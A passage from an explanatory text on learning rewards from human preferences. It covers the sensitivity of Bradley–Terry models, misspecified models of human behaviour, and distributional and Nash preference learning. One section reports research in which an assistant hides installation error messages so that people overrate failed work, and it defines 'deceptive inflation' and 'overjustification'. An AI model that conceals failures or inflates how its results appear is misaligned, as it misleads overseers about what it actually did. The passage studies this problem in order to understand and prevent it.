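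The choice percentages are sometimes enough to identify the groups. In the 60/40 example, B always beats C, which rules out every ranking with C above B. If everyone answers without noise, the remaining percentages then leave only the two original groups. Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps, because someone who picks A over B and B over C has in effect ranked all three. Removing annotator identifiers from a dataset loses this information.

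### How much damage can a small error do?

Even a small error in the choice probabilities can matter when preferences are strong. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a dataset in which people choose option 1 over option 3 with probability 0.99, and option 3 over option 2 with probability 0.02. Nobody compares options 1 and 2, so the model has to work out that probability from the other two. If training pushes the 0.99 up to 0.9999, the model gives option 1 a 99.5% chance of beating option 2. If training lets it slip to 0.9801, the chance is 50%. (The paper prints about 96% for the first figure, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

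This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps, which also made those gaps hard to estimate. Raising the choice probability from 0.9801 to 0.9999 adds about two percentage points but increases the reward gap by 5.3.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO on preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference for one pair at 99%, varied it for a second pair and gave no data about the third. The model's preference on the third pair sometimes swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data, though some swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them.

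They also prove that the Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking of three or more options is less sensitive in this sense, and suggest collecting longer rankings. The theorem supports this suggestion less than it may seem to, because it doesn't show that the fitted rewards are more stable. It concerns the probability of one complete ranking, which is the product of several factors below 1 and so has less room to vary.

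Other results concern learning from demonstrations when the learner's model of behaviour may be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both a bad result and a good one. The bad one applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, however small the permitted error, there is a person whose behaviour stays within that error but whose reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by adding a tall, narrow spike to their action distribution at each action in the dataset. These spikes barely change the person's overall behaviour, but they dominate the likelihood.

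Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset so exactly. The good result rules out such spikes by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ, for both the real person and the assumed model. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model,

where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve. As the model of the person improves, this upper limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

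Hong and colleagues tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually replaced it with one that imitated the players. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. The test was fairly easy because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

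*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, so the paper measures error by how differently they rank policies. By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the softmax models, guarantees that a small error in behaviour leads to only a small error in the reward.

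Suppose people choose between the pavement and the lane. If they pick the pavement 50.1% of the time, its reward is slightly higher than the lane's, and if they pick it 49.9% of the time, its reward is slightly lower. The behaviour is almost the same, but the order of the rewards is reversed. With β = 1, the true gap is only 0.004 points, so picking the wrong action loses almost no reward. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of the reward and counts the reversal as a complete failure. Ignoring scale is safer if β is unknown, because a person who cares a great deal about the difference but chooses very carelessly would also pick each action about half the time.

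They also show that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can ruin the inferred reward. Demonstrations don't determine potential shaping, so the learned reward may include a shaping term with a very large potential. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.91 when the true value is 0.90, and the potential of the customer's door is 1,000. Shaping terms built with 0.91 don't cancel under 0.90, so every action that leads to the door gets a spurious bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points. An error in the assumed dynamics can do similar damage when rewards depend on the next state. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

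Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of these failures. For example, fixing the reward of a reference action would stop the learner from adding an arbitrary potential. These particular errors can't affect an ordinary chatbot dataset, where people choose between single replies.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that when people were irrational in a way softmax doesn't describe, a learner's accuracy fell far more if it assumed softmax choices than if it modeled the irrationality correctly. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the person looked ahead infers that the poor reward is nearly as good as the better one.

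### People who see only part of what happened

Someone may also follow the softmax rule exactly but misjudge the options because they can't see everything the agent did. Lang and colleagues model such a person as choosing based on the return they expect given what they saw. The reward fitted in the standard way then reflects how good the behaviour looks to that person, which may differ from how good it is.

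In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points and a failed one 0, and a person who sees no errors is 90% sure that the installation worked. This person then values a failure with hidden errors at 5.4 points. With β = 1, they choose it over a failure with visible errors 99.5% of the time, although both are worth 0.

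Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given course of events always looks the same to the person, a policy that is best for the learned reward but not for the true one must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. Deceptive inflation means making people overestimate the policy's results more often or by more. Overjustification means accepting worse results to keep people from underestimating them, as when an assistant fills the screen with unnecessary logs to prove it is working.

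A learner that knows what people believe can correct for some of this. In the example, the choices imply only that 0.9 times the value of success plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure equals 5.4. Values of 6 for success and 0 for a hidden failure satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and 9. If people never see anything that distinguishes the two outcomes, their choices can't rule out a reward that favours hidden failures.

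### Alternatives to a single reward

Developers who don't trust a single reward can learn less from the choices or use a richer model. The table shows the option each approach would lead to in the 60/40 example, assuming all pairs are equally common.

| Approach | Picks | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted reward | B | any record of disagreement |
| Order by counting wins | B | the size of the gaps |
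| A distribution of scores | A or B, depending on how the developer uses it | a single ranking without a further decision |
| Pairwise preferences with no reward | A | a score that can be added up over time |

Counting wins is the simplest alternative. According to Fang and colleagues, such methods are fast and robust, but they don't use indirect evidence, such as response A beating B when B has beaten C. A ranking alone is enough to pick the best response but not to evaluate a gamble. In the 60/40 example, counting gives the same ranking as the fitted reward, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

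A developer can represent different kinds of annotator by fitting a *mixture model*, in which each type has its own reward function and the choice probability is a weighted average over types. Fang and colleagues call these models notoriously difficult to analyse. The developer still has to decide how much each type's preferences should count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need explicit types. Their *distributional preference learning* gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

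Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. In the 60/40 example, A could score 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, while B always scores 3 and C always scores 2. This reproduces all three choice probabilities exactly. B has the highest mean (3, against 2.8 for A), A has the highest median, and a cautious developer who compares the lowest plausible scores would rank A last.

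The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They measured how often the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table gives the results for the version with fixed scores.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
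|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary use | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% of scores | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when the researchers used its low end, which penalizes responses that are helpful but harmful. The distributions also showed, without any labels, that the data were mixed. With normal distributions, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. However, using the low end lets a minority veto a response most people like, as happens to A.

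*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also learns a probability for each of several ratings, and notes that disagreement among annotators can show up as separate peaks in this distribution. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The benchmarks test whether the model identifies the better response, so they don't show that the peaks correspond to real groups of people. Both methods also treat the scores of two responses as independent, so they discard the information that people who like one response tend to dislike another.

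The last approach learns the probability that people prefer one response to another and never converts it into a reward. Raheja and Pochhi describe a version called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each proposes a response, and the one people prefer wins. Training aims to find a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the 60/40 example, that policy always picks A, which wins 60% of the time against either alternative.

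The game also has a solution when preferences are circular. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Each response then beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other two-thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, while the game's solution is to use each response a third of the time.

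A policy trained this way ignores how much people care, so it would also leave out the Pell Grant information, which loses 80% of comparisons. Training this way is also harder over several steps. With a reward, a developer can add up the scores of the replies in a conversation. But knowing that people prefer one first reply 60% of the time and one second reply 70% of the time doesn't determine which conversation they would prefer, so developers would have to ask people to compare whole conversations.
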